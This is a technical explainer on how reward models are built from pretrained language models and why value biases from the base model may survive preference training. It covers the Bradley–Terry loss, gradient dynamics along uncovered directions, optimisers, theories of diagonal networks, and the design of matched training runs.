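# Path dependence in reward model training and the persistence of biases from the pretrained model

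## How a reward model is made from a pretrained language model

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward, which should be higher for responses that people prefer. Developers use reward models to train and steer chat assistants because human judges can compare only a small share of the answers that training requires. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's introductory book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces its origins to economics, philosophy, optimal control and recent machine learning.

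Developers usually build a reward model from a base model, a language model that has already learned to predict text from a very large corpus and has often been trained further to follow instructions. Teams use different base models, and the choice seems to affect the resulting reward model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found that reward models built on Meta's Llama favoured words about individual goals while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, even when the preference data and training procedure were identical. If more preference data would remove such a difference, correcting it is mostly a matter of budget. If not, the base model has an influence on the reward model that more feedback of the same kind cannot remove.

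### From word predictions to a single score

A language model has two parts (*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, 2025). The backbone turns a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) into a hidden representation, a list of numbers that encodes features of the text. The unembedding matrix turns that list into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and from these scores the model computes how likely each token is to come next.

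To make a reward model, developers throw away the unembedding matrix and put in its place a layer that outputs one number. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) writes the result as

$$r(x,y) = \phi^{\top} e(x,y)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $e(x,y)$ the hidden representation and $\phi$ a list of weights of the same length. The layer multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the products. The network could produce such a number after every token, but the usual practice is to keep only the one at the final token, when the whole response has gone in.

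This design has changed little. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues took a model they had already fine-tuned to summarise Reddit posts and added "a randomly initialized linear head that outputs a scalar value". OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), describes the same operation on a 6-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. The team avoided the 175-billion-parameter version partly because training it as a reward model could be unstable. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) still gives this kind of network, with the loss function described below, as the standard recipe.

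The scoring layer is therefore new. Before training, its parameters $\phi$ are random, so its scores rank responses more or less arbitrarily. The reward model inherits the base model's internal features, $e(x,y)$, but no ready-made reward. If those features sharply separate talk of freedom from talk of love, the scoring layer can pick up that distinction with little training; if they barely separate the two, training has to build the distinction first. Training usually changes the inherited features as well as the scoring layer.

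Developers mostly begin from a model that can already follow instructions, since this can make the reward model more accurate. In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark of about 3,000 preference judgements. The reward model built from the purely pretrained version scored 72.9. The one built from a version that had gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, scored 84.2. Across 40 chat models, they also found that replacing the Llama model with the best alternative of similar size raised the score by 3% to 14%. These results show differences in accuracy but don't establish whether the reward models also differ in what they value.

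### The Bradley–Terry loss

The training data consist of preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a label for the one that a judge preferred. The judge is usually a person, though many datasets now use a language model. To learn from such labels, developers need a rule that connects scores to choices, and nearly all of them take it from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Under this model the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

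$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The Bradley–Terry loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the actual label:

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

with $y_w$ for the preferred response (the winner) and $y_l$ for the other. Training lowers the average of this quantity over the dataset.

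Suppose a reward model gives the preferred response a score of 2.5 and the other 1.5. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368)$, or about 0.73, so the model predicts that judges will choose the first response about 73 times in 100. The loss is $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31. If the scores had been equal, the probability would have been 0.5 and the loss 0.69. If the judge had preferred the response with the lower score, the loss would have been 1.31.

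Only the difference between the scores enters the formula. Take any reward model $r$ and define a new one by adding a quantity $C(x)$ that depends on the prompt and not on the response. Then

$$\big[r(x,y_w) + C(x)\big] - \big[r(x,y_l) + C(x)\big] = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

and the loss is the same for every pair. Scores of 102.5 and 101.5 fit the label exactly as well as 2.5 and 1.5, and the constant may be 100 for one prompt and minus 7 for the next. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, call the Bradley–Terry model "underdetermined" for this reason. The size of the differences, by contrast, is not free. Doubling every score in the example would double the difference to 2 and raise the predicted probability to 0.88.

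Raw scores from two reward models are therefore not comparable, and researchers have worked around this in several ways. Stiennon and colleagues shifted all scores so that the reference summaries in their dataset averaged zero. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to take medians over several reward models, so they added a small penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair near zero. *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) reports reward differences for each configuration. Christian and colleagues compared how reward models rank single words as answers to the same prompt, because an added constant cannot change that ranking.

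Preference data determine some reward differences regardless of the weights from which training started. If 73 of 100 judges prefer the first of two responses, the average loss over their labels is lowest when $\sigma$ of the reward difference equals 0.73, so the difference is $\log(73/27)$, very nearly 1. If the data determine the difference between A and B and the difference between B and C, they also determine the difference between A and C, because the differences add. The data-supported solution is the set of reward differences determined in this way.

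Real datasets constrain a reward model far less than this example suggests. Most pairs have only one or a few labels, and most possible responses appear in no pair. For example, a dataset may never compare "love" and "freedom" as one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever. A trained reward model still scores both, by generalising from other text through its features. Two models can fit the same labels equally well and still generalise differently, which researchers call underspecification.

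### What developers do with the scores

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-$n$ selection, which needs no further training. A chat model writes $n$ answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. In reinforcement learning, developers instead train the chat model to produce high-scoring answers more often. They add a penalty for moving too far from the chat model they started with, because training for high scores tends to produce answers that the reward model mistakenly scores highly.

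Christian and colleagues give the ideal result of this procedure as a formula:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_x}\, \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(\beta\, r(x,y)\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ gives the probabilities of answers before reinforcement learning, and $\pi_r$ gives them afterward. $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward counts, and $Z_x$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Adding $C(x)$ to the reward multiplies the exponential and $Z_x$ by the same factor, which cancels. The constant doesn't affect best-of-$n$ selection either, because all $n$ answers respond to the same prompt. Two reward models that agree on all differences in reward between answers to the same prompt would therefore train the same chat model, other things being equal. If they disagree on these differences, the answers users read can change.

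### The vocabulary of a training run

A training run starts from an initialisation. For a reward model, this is the base model's weights plus the new scoring layer. At each step, the training program computes the loss on a small batch of pairs and changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. The learning rate sets the size of these changes. An epoch is one full pass through the dataset. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at a given step, which lets researchers examine the model as it was at that point in training.

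A seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices. The pretraining seed fixes the language model's starting weights and the order of its training text. The fine-tuning seed fixes the new layer's starting weights and the order of the preference pairs. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Butterfly Effect* that in an early "chaotic" phase of training, even a tiny disturbance makes two otherwise identical runs diverge, though later disturbances have much less effect.

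Many teams use a method such as LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead of training all the base model's weights. LoRA freezes those weights and trains a small addition to each of the chosen weight matrices. Each addition is the product of two thin matrices. At rank 32, the addition to a 2,000 by 2,000 matrix has 128,000 trainable numbers, compared with four million in the matrix itself. Developers commonly train the scoring layer in full as well, because it has no pretrained weights.

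Christian and colleagues trained their reward models for two epochs with rank-32 LoRA, a learning rate of 0.00001, batches of 16 pairs and fixed seeds, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. With a dataset of about 77,000 pairs, two epochs come to roughly 9,600 steps.

### What path dependence means here

Path dependence means that the final model depends on where training started or the route it took, and not only on the data and the loss. *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, a post on the Alignment Forum, defines the term slightly more broadly, as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of the training process. A commenter on the post suggested that some training processes are probably highly path-dependent and others are not, and the person who replied agreed. It seems sensible to ask the question of reward models in the same way, for a particular recipe and particular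 data, because the answer for one recipe may not hold for another.

To compare reward models built from different base models, researchers give two base models a new scoring layer each and train both in the same way on the same preference pairs. They then choose a measure of behaviour, such as how far a reward model ranks words about family above words about success. The difference between the two reward models on that measure is the base-model gap. An effect of the initialisation washes out if it shrinks toward zero as preference data or training increase. Researchers have to compare scores rather than weights because base models from different families have different shapes and sizes. The same reader of the Alignment Forum post noted that low path dependence is hard to prove, since one would have to show that two models are equivalent on practically all inputs. A gap of zero on one measure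 is much weaker evidence, because any single measure covers only a small part of a model's behaviour.

"More training" can mean running more steps on a fixed set of pairs or collecting more distinct pairs. Running more steps on a fixed set soon stops helping. *RLBFF* (2025), which presents a method for training reward models on yes-or-no judgements, limited its Bradley–Terry model to one epoch because such models are known to overfit beyond that, as they begin to memorise their training pairs and become less accurate on new ones. Christian and colleagues varied the number of distinct pairs from 13,000 to 106,000. They trained for two epochs each time, so the number of steps also grew, from about 1,600 to about 13,000. Either change could partly explain a smaller gap at the end of the larger run.

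Adding more pairs also doesn't necessarily add variety. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt. These pairs overlap so much that shuffling them into one dataset made the reward model overfit within a single pass. Keeping all the pairs from a prompt in one batch fixed the problem. For values inherited from the pretrained model, variety probably matters more than the number of pairs, because another 10,000 comparisons of summaries may do nothing to teach the reward model how to rank "love" against "freedom".

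Two reward models can agree with each other without matching what people prefer. Eisenstein and colleagues give an example in which several reward models all gave a positive score to a long-winded reply that did not answer the question. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to produce its data, and that those who labelled the training set agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on data from four-fifths of the labellers predicted those labellers' choices with 72.4% accuracy and the remaining fifth's with 69.6%. Even a reward model that had reached the data-supported solution exactly, with no trace of its base model left, would have learned the judgements of a small group of people who often disagreed.

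## What gradient training erases from the starting point and what it keeps

A training step on a preference pair changes a reward model only through what differs between the two responses. Training overwrites the model's initial scoring of common differences quickly and of rare ones slowly. If a difference occurs in no pair, its initial scoring can remain unchanged. This is clearest when the reward model's features are fixed, because training then changes only the scoring layer. Theorists often study this case. For example, *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) suggests obtaining the features by removing the last layer of a pretrained language model, so only the weights of the new last layer need to be learned.

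### Directions that no pair covers

Write the reward as

$$r(x,y) = w^{\top} e(x,y)$$

where $e(x,y)$ is the list of features, as before, and $w$ now stands for the scoring weights. For pair number $i$, let $d_i$ be the features of the preferred response minus the features of the other. The Bradley–Terry loss on that pair is $-\log \sigma(w^{\top} d_i)$, and its gradient is

$$\nabla L_i = -\,\sigma(-w^{\top} d_i)\; d_i$$

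The factor $\sigma(-w^{\top} d_i)$ is the probability that the model currently gives to the response the judge rejected. A training step moves the weights against the gradient, so it adds a positive multiple of $d_i$ to $w$, and the multiple is larger when the model is more wrong. After any number of steps,

$$w_t = w_0 + \sum_i a_i\, d_i, \qquad a_i \ge 0$$

If a direction $u$ is orthogonal to every $d_i$, so that $u^{\top} d_i = 0$ for all pairs, then multiplying both sides by $u^{\top}$ gives $u^{\top} w_t = u^{\top} w_0$. Training never changes this part of the starting weights, regardless of the learning rate or the length of the run. Adding pairs can change it only if at least one has a feature difference with a nonzero component along $u$.

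*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) reaches the same limit statistically, finding that comparisons can identify only the weight directions that affect reward differences. The arbitrary constant $C(x)$, which they cannot identify, is harmless because it never affects a ranking. A direction the comparisons don't cover causes harm when new responses differ along it, because the reward model then ranks them by its starting weights.

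Training also keeps the starting difference between the weights of features that always occur together. Suppose that in every pair one response is friendlier in tone and more concerned with family than the other, by one unit each, and that judges choose that response 88% of the time. The data determine the sum of the two weights, which must be 2, but not their difference. A run that starts with weights of 0.5 for tone and −0.5 for family adds 1 to both and ends at 1.5 and 0.5, while a run that starts at −0.5 and 0.5 ends at 0.5 and 1.5. The two reward models give the same score difference on every training pair, but the first scores a friendly answer about work above a cool answer about family, and the second does the opposite.

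Developers usually train many of the base model's own weights as well. The reward is not linear in those weights, but it is nearly linear for small changes to them. Each weight then acts like a scoring weight, and the sensitivity of the reward to that weight acts like its feature. Researchers call training "lazy" when this approximation holds, because the features barely change. In that case the inherited weights take the place of $w_0$. If a model has 8 billion trainable weights and 106,000 preference pairs, the pairs cover at most 106,000 directions, and training leaves the weights almost unchanged along the rest. Many of the uncovered directions probably have no noticeable effect on behaviour, so their number is a poor measure of how much bias survives.

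### How quickly the covered directions change

Along the directions that the pairs do cover, training moves the weights toward the data-supported solution $w^*$. Near $w^*$ the speed depends on the curvature of the average loss,

$$H = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i \sigma(w^{\top} d_i)\,\big[1 - \sigma(w^{\top} d_i)\big]\; d_i d_i^{\top}$$

If the curvature along some direction is $h$ and the learning rate is $\eta$, $t$ steps multiply the remaining error by $(1-\eta h)^t$. For a feature that differs by 1 in a fraction $p$ of the pairs, independently of the other features, and is equal in the rest, $h$ is at most $0.25p$, because $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ peaks at 0.25 when the model is undecided.

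With a learning rate of 0.08, a feature that differs in every pair has a factor of 0.98 per step, and half of its initial error disappears in about 34 steps. A feature that differs in 2% of pairs has a factor of 0.9996 and needs about 1,700 steps. Two epochs in batches of 16, the schedule that Christian and colleagues used, come to 1,625 steps for 13,000 pairs and 13,250 steps for 106,000. The rare feature would keep 52% of its initial error after the shorter run and 0.5% after the longer one. (Their learning rate of 0.00001 is not comparable with the 0.08 here, since each step in a large network moves a great many weights at once.)

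The curvature is an average over pairs, so adding pairs of the same kind does not raise it. The extra pairs lengthen the training run if the number of epochs stays the same, and they make $w^*$ less dependent on the chance errors of a few judges. Adding pairs in which a neglected feature differs raises the curvature for that feature.

Learning slows further when the model is already confident. If it gives a probability of 0.95 to the labels of the relevant pairs, $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ is 0.0475, and learning along that direction runs at about a fifth of its top speed. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons across the space of features, the estimated reward approaches the true one up to an additive constant. The same product appears in the denominator of its error bound, so the bound loosens when one response wins nearly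 every time, and the paper recommends comparing responses that are fairly close in reward. The theorem describes the best case for erasing the pretrained model's biases, and it requires comparisons wherever the reward model will later give scores.

### When the model can fit every label

In the cases so far, training had a finite solution to approach. One usually exists when there are few features and the judges are human. OpenAI's labellers agreed only about 73% of the time, so no small set of weights could fit all their judgments. But a network with billions of weights can often fit every label in its training set, including the mistaken ones, and then no finite solution exists. Once every preferred response scores higher than its rival, doubling all the weights lowers the loss further, and so does doubling them again.

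Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out where the weights go in this case. For a linear model, any sufficiently small learning rate and any starting point, gradient descent gives

$$w(t) = \hat{w} \log t + \rho(t)$$

Here $\hat{w}$ is the maximum-margin solution, the shortest weight vector that separates the responses in every pair by at least 1. The remainder $\rho(t)$, which contains what is left of the starting point, stays bounded for almost all datasets. Since the other term grows without limit, the direction of $w$ converges to that of $\hat{w}$ from any starting point. With squared error, the end point of training generally depends on where it began.

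Convergence is very slow. The loss falls like $1/t$, but the distance between the direction of $w$ and that of $\hat{w}$ falls only like $1/\log t$. If $\hat{w}$ and the remainder both have length 1, the remainder is 14% as long as the learned part after 1,625 steps and 11% as long after 13,250. Halving the 14% would take about 2.6 million steps, because halving $1/\log t$ means squaring $t$. Soudry and colleagues saw the same slowness in an image classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003, while the norm of the weights only doubled, from 13.6 to 27.5. Reward model training normally stops after one or two epochs, so the theorem's guarantee about starting points has little practical relevance there.

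That guarantee does not cover every pair of responses. The vector $\hat{w}$ is a combination of the differences $d_i$, so it has no component along an uncovered direction. It assigns equal reward to two responses that differ only in that direction, so the unchanged starting weights determine their ranking. Training never changes this ranking, although the starting weights' contribution becomes small relative to other reward differences as training goes on.

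*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* applies the theorem to reward models with a scoring layer. If the features are fixed, the training responses are one token long and the model can fit the labels, the scoring layer eventually ranks correctly every unseen pair that the maximum-margin vector ranks correctly, whatever its starting values. Those random starting values therefore matter less as training continues. But the maximum-margin vector depends on the features, which come from the base model.

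### How much survives a limited run

A simple way to represent limited training is to add a penalty for moving away from the start and then solve the problem exactly:

$$\min_w \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log\sigma(w^{\top} d_i) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\, \lVert w - w_0 \rVert^2$$

For a feature that differs by 1 in a fraction $p$ of the $n$ pairs, the data pull toward $w^*$ with a strength of about $0.25pn$, and the penalty pulls toward $w_0$ with strength $\lambda$. The solution is a weighted average of the two, in which the starting value has the share

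$$\text{retained share} = \frac{\lambda}{\lambda + 0.25\,pn}$$

With $\lambda = 100$ the shares come out as follows.

| Fraction of pairs in which the feature differs | Retained with 13,000 pairs | Retained with 106,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.004 |
| 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| 0.001 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

The value of $\lambda$ is arbitrary, though it corresponds roughly to the earlier example with a learning rate of 0.08. For the feature that differs in 2% of pairs, the penalty gives 0.61 and the step-by-step calculation gave 0.52. At 106,000 pairs the gap is wider, 0.16 against 0.005, because the penalty's share declines in proportion to $1/n$ while the step-by-step share declines exponentially. The penalty is therefore a conservative approximation of a long run. Both calculations put the rows in the same order and give the same result for the last row.

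If two reward models had the same features and differed only in their starting weights, the gap between them on each feature would shrink by exactly these shares. Most measures of behaviour mix several features. Suppose a measure adds up three of them, with fractions of 1, 0.02 and 0, and that the initial gap on each is 1. The total gap is 3 before training, 1.64 after 13,000 pairs and 1.16 after 106,000. It is approaching 1, though someone watching it fall could easily conclude that it was approaching zero. The part that remains, which no amount of data of the same kind removes, is the floor of the gap.

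The penalised problem has a Bayesian interpretation. Its solution is the most probable set of weights given the labels, under a prior in which each weight is normally distributed around its value in $w_0$ with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, here 0.1. For the feature that differs in every pair, the data overwhelm the prior, and 13,000 pairs reduce the standard deviation from 0.1 to about 0.017. If a feature never differs, its standard deviation is still 0.1 after a million pairs, and the best guess for its weight is still the value in $w_0$. The posterior standard deviation shows which weights still depend on the prior, but an ordinary reward model outputs only a single number for each response, with no indication of whether that number depends on the starting point.

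Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Inspired Pretrain-Then-Finetune for Small-Data, Large-Scale Optimization*, found a comparable pattern in a different field. They pretrained small Transformers on synthetic data about product demand and fine-tuned them on scarce real observations. When the synthetic data reflected wrong assumptions, fine-tuning gradually reduced the resulting bias, and did so more effectively as the number of products grew. Coverage in their problem is thin, but every product has at least some observations, whereas a preference dataset can have none for some contrasts.

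### Adam and weight decay

The derivations above assume plain gradient descent. Most developers of language models use Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's update by the recent typical size of that weight's gradients. This tends to speed up learning along directions with small gradients, so common and rare features are learned at more similar speeds. Adam can also change directions that the training data doesn't cover, which plain gradient descent never does.

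Suppose, for example, that every feature difference is a multiple of $(2,1)$ and the data determine that $2w_1 + w_2 = 5$. Starting from $(0,0)$, gradient descent moves in proportion to $(2,1)$ and ends at $(2,1)$. Adam evens out the updates to the two weights, so it moves along $(1,1)$ and ends near $(1.67, 1.67)$. Both solutions fit the data, but they generalise differently. If training instead starts from $(1,-2)$, which differs from $(0,0)$ only in the direction the data don't cover, gradient descent ends at $(3,-1)$ and Adam near $(2.67, -0.33)$. With either optimiser, the end points of the two runs differ by exactly $(1,-2)$, as their starting points did. Adam does change the component in the uncovered direction, but by the same amount in both runs.

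The result for labels that a model can fit perfectly is also weaker under Adam. In a toy problem with one feature scaled up 20 times, Soudry and colleagues found that gradient descent approached the maximum-margin direction, but Adam had not reached it after two million epochs. They also cite later work on AdaGrad, a related optimiser, whose final direction can depend on the starting point and the step size. In their experiments, gradient descent still approached the maximum-margin direction when they added momentum or computed gradients on random batches.

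Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so it gradually erases the starting point even along directions the training data doesn't cover. It pulls those components toward zero, which may not match judges' preferences, though it would bring two models with the same features closer together. The effect is usually tiny over a short run. With a decay coefficient of 0.01, a learning rate of 0.00001 and 13,000 steps, the weights lose about 0.13% of their size.

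With LoRA, weight decay has the opposite effect, because it acts only on the small trainable addition, and shrinking that addition to zero restores the base model. Decay therefore pulls the model back toward its initialisation, much like the penalty with $\lambda$ above, and stronger decay preserves more of what the base model contributed. The new scoring layer is an exception if it trains in full, because decay pulls it toward zero.

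### Inherited features without an inherited score

If the weights of the new scoring layer all start at zero, every response begins with the same score. Reward models trained from two different base models can still differ, because the base models supply different features.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* derives how one training step on a pair changes the score of some other response $\bar{y}$ to a prompt $\bar{x}$, again with fixed features:

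$$\Delta r(\bar{x},\bar{y}) = \eta\, \sigma(-w^{\top} d_i)\; e(\bar{x},\bar{y})^{\top} d_i$$

The score of $\bar{y}$ rises if its features in the base model's representation are more similar to those of the preferred response than to those of the rejected one. If one base model places "freedom" near the careful, factual answers that judges tend to prefer, and another places "love" there, training on the same preference pairs will raise the score of "freedom" with the first model and "love" with the second.

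A reward model also learns a preference faster when its base model represents the relevant feature more strongly. Suppose a contrast appears in 2% of pairs, and one base model represents it with a difference of 3 units and another with a difference of 0.3. Curvature grows with the square of the difference, so the first reward model learns the preference 100 times as fast. At the learning rate used earlier, the first would have learned 99.7% of the reward difference that the data support after 1,625 steps, and the second would have learned 6%. After 13,250 steps the second would have reached 38%. Neither model started with a preference, so the gap comes entirely from how fast they learned, and it would close with enough training.

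These calculations keep the features fixed. When training also changes the features (the feature-learning or "rich" regime), the base model influences the result differently. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) analyses this influence in diagonal linear networks, which are about the simplest models that can learn features. Each input feature passes through its own first-layer weight $a$ and output weight $v$, and its overall coefficient is their product, $\beta = va$. (The full model has two such paths per feature, one for positive and one for negative coefficients.) Gradient descent changes $\beta$ at a speed proportional to $a^2 + v^2$, so a feature with large weights learns quickly, while one with weights near zero learns very slowly at first.

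Their procedure resembles how a reward model is made. They train the network on a first task until it makes no errors. They then keep the first-layer weights, reset the output weights to a small common value, and cancel the positive path against the negative one so that the network outputs zero for every input. They then train it on a second task, again until it makes no errors. Features that were useful in the first task still have large first-layer weights, so they get a head start in the second.

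When many sets of coefficients fit the second task perfectly, Theorem 4.1 of the paper identifies the one that training finds. It is the set with the lowest total cost, where a coefficient of size $z$ costs

$$q_k(z) = \frac{\sqrt{k}}{4}\left(1 - \sqrt{1+\zeta^2} + \zeta\,\operatorname{arcsinh}\zeta\right), \qquad \zeta = \frac{2z}{\sqrt{k}}$$

The number $k$ differs from feature to feature and carries the memory of pretraining. With the output weights reset to zero, it is

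$$\sqrt{k} = 2c\,(1+s)\left(1 + \sqrt{1 + (b/c)^2}\right)$$

where $b$ is the coefficient that the feature had after pretraining, $c$ is the overall scale of the weights before pretraining, and $s$, between −1 and 1, is positive if the first layer had the larger weights at that time. A larger $b$ gives a larger $k$, and a larger $k$ makes the same coefficient cheaper.

For example, suppose $c = 0.01$ and $s = 0$. For a feature with a pretrained coefficient of 1, $\sqrt{k}$ is about 2.02, and a new coefficient of 1 adds about 0.23 to the penalty. For a feature that pretraining never used, $\sqrt{k}$ is 0.04, and the same coefficient adds about 1.81, nearly eight times as much. If the two features always have the same value in the second task, the data determine only the sum of their coefficients. The total penalty is lowest when that sum is divided in proportion to $\sqrt{k}$, which gives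 about 98% of it to the pretrained feature. A network that had used the other feature in pretraining would give that feature the 98% instead. It would fit the data equally well but make different predictions on inputs where the two features differ.

This preference applies only among solutions that fit the data perfectly. If the second task includes enough examples in which the two features differ, only one pair of coefficients fits, and training reaches it however strongly the preference weighs against it. The pretrained features then affect only how soon the network gets there. In this theory, as in the linear one, if training runs to the end, pretraining affects the final model only when more than one solution fits the data.

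How strongly the network prefers old features depends on the scales of its weights. Anguita and colleagues describe four regimes.

| Regime | What training prefers among perfect fits | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | Small squared coefficients, with a discount for features in proportion to their pretrained size | Small initial weights, with the first layer dominant |
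| Lazy, independent of pretraining | Small squared coefficients, all features alike | Very large initial weights or very large new output weights |
| Rich, independent of pretraining | Few nonzero coefficients, all features alike | Output layer dominant before pretraining, small new output weights |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | Few nonzero coefficients, with some discount for pretrained features | Intermediate balance between the layers |

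The paper proves that a network can't have both the strongest preference for few features and the strongest dependence on pretraining. It also finds that the balance between layers has little effect if the network had too little pretraining data to learn the pretraining task properly.

To test whether these scales matter in a larger network, the team pretrained an image classifier on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on the other two, repeating this with fifty random splits. As the theory predicts, smaller weights in the early layers improved accuracy on new images after fine-tuning, and larger weights overall reduced it. Individual settings did not always rank in a consistent order. The experiment also did not control how many features the two tasks shared, so it supports the theory's general picture more than its exact formula.

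### Fine-tuning that keeps the old output

The reset to zero output suits a reward model with a new scoring layer. In other cases the starting network already has opinions about the new task, for instance when a team takes a finished reward model and trains it further. Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks*, analyse this case in the same kind of network. In the limit where both layers have equally large weights, the cost of a coefficient depends mainly on the sign it had at the start:

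- A coefficient $\beta$ that keeps its inherited sign costs nothing.
- A coefficient on a feature that started at zero costs $\lvert\beta\rvert$.
- A coefficient that reverses its inherited sign costs $2\lvert\beta\rvert$.

The inherited size hardly matters. The result also differs from the theory with a reset, in which positive and negative coefficients are equally hard to learn. A network that starts out favouring relationship words would learn the opposite preference less easily than one that starts out neutral.

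More data overcome this if the labels contain no noise. The paper proves that training then recovers the true coefficients exactly, with high probability, once the number of examples exceeds a constant times

$$s_0 + f_0 + m \log d$$

where $s_0$ is the number of features that truly matter, $f_0$ the number of irrelevant features that the network inherited, $d$ the number of all features, and $m$ the number of relevant ones that were missing or had the wrong sign at the start. A good starting point saves data because it makes $m$ small. A bad one costs data without changing the final answer.

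With noisy labels, training has to stop before the network begins to fit the noise. Declèves and colleagues prove that a suitable stopping time exists at which the network has found every relevant feature and added no new irrelevant ones. Irrelevant features inherited from the initialisation may remain, and a larger sample does not in general remove them. However, the total error in the coefficients, including the error from these features, has an upper limit proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so four times as much data halves that limit. An inherited feature may therefore persist, but with an ever smaller weight. Declèves and colleagues note that the weighted Lasso, a standard method with an explicit penalty on every coefficient, would drive these leftover weights to zero.

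The reassuring parts of this analysis assume that only a few features matter and that the features vary independently and at random. Under these assumptions, and without noise, the network can recover the true coefficients from fewer examples than there are features. The examples leave some directions uncovered, but the network's bias toward adding few new features still leads it to the right solution. Preference datasets don't guarantee this recovery, because length, tone, subject and accuracy tend to vary together and some contrasts never appear.

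### What these models can say about language models

Both theories of diagonal networks use squared error, for which the starting point can influence the end point however long training continues. Reward models use a logistic loss, for which that influence fades if the model can fit every label and training continues long enough. Soudry and colleagues point to follow-up work on a closely related two-layer model in which changing from squared to exponential loss removed the dependence on initialisation. Since reward model training stops early, it may in practice look more like the squared-error case, but none of these theorems covers a run of one or two epochs on noisy preferences.

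A diagonal network also gives every feature its own weights. In a language model, features share weights, so training on one contrast can shift another that appears in no pair. An uncovered direction, which never changes in the linear model, can therefore change in a language model, but the labels do not control how. An inherited preference between "love" and "freedom" could fade, grow or reverse as a side effect of comparisons about something else, and the effect could differ between two base models.

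Some evidence suggests that the linear picture still explains much of what happens when training can change all the weights. In one such experiment, reported in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, four language models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters were trained as reward models on responses that agreed or disagreed with a statement. They then ranked unseen paraphrases of those responses perfectly. The fixed-feature theory had predicted this from the base models' representations. The maximum-margin vector ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly with features from instruction-tuned models, and about 97% of them with features from purely pretrained ones. So the inherited representation can largely determine how a reward model generalises, even when training can change it. However, every training pair in this test covered the contrast being measured. For a value contrast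 that few pairs cover, the theory predicts a slower or incomplete change. The size of that change depends on how often the preference data separate the two values and how strongly each base model represents the difference, both of which have to be measured.

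## How checkpoints and matched training runs can show convergence

To find out whether preference data removes an inherited bias, researchers need to compare reward models that differ only in their base model and track how their differences change as they train on more preference data. Published reward models rarely allow this because they also differ in training data, losses and learning rates. Researchers therefore train their own models in matched runs.

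### The matched runs

Researchers train reward models from two or more base models on the same preference pairs with identical settings. To test for convergence, they repeat this with several dataset sizes. Ideally each dataset contains all of the next smaller one, so that a change in the gap between models can't come from using different pairs. Researchers also repeat every run with several fine-tuning seeds, save checkpoints throughout, and score the same test responses with every checkpoint. These responses should be unlike those in the preference data, because an inherited preference is most likely to survive where the data provide little evidence.

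| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Same base model and pairs, different fine-tuning seeds | Noise from the scoring layer's starting weights and the order of the pairs |
| Different base models, same pairs and number of steps | The base-model gap, plus that noise |
| Same base model, more pairs, same number of steps | The effect of greater variety in the data |
| Successive checkpoints of one run | How far the scores still move as training continues |
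| The base-model gap at successive checkpoints or dataset sizes | Whether the reward models converge |

Comparing runs at the same step helps separate the effect of data variety from that of training length. A two-epoch run on 13,000 pairs ends after 1,625 steps, using every pair twice. After the same number of steps, a run on 106,000 pairs has used 26,000 different pairs once each. If the gap is smaller in the larger run at that point, the greater variety of pairs is the likely reason, provided both runs used the same learning rate up to then.

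Checkpoints are most useful early in a run, when the scores change fastest. At the 1,000-step interval that Christian and colleagues used, a 13,000-pair run has only one checkpoint before its last. Spacing checkpoints at 100, 200, 400, 800 steps and so on would take little extra compute. A measurement at step zero is not very informative, because the scoring layer is still random.

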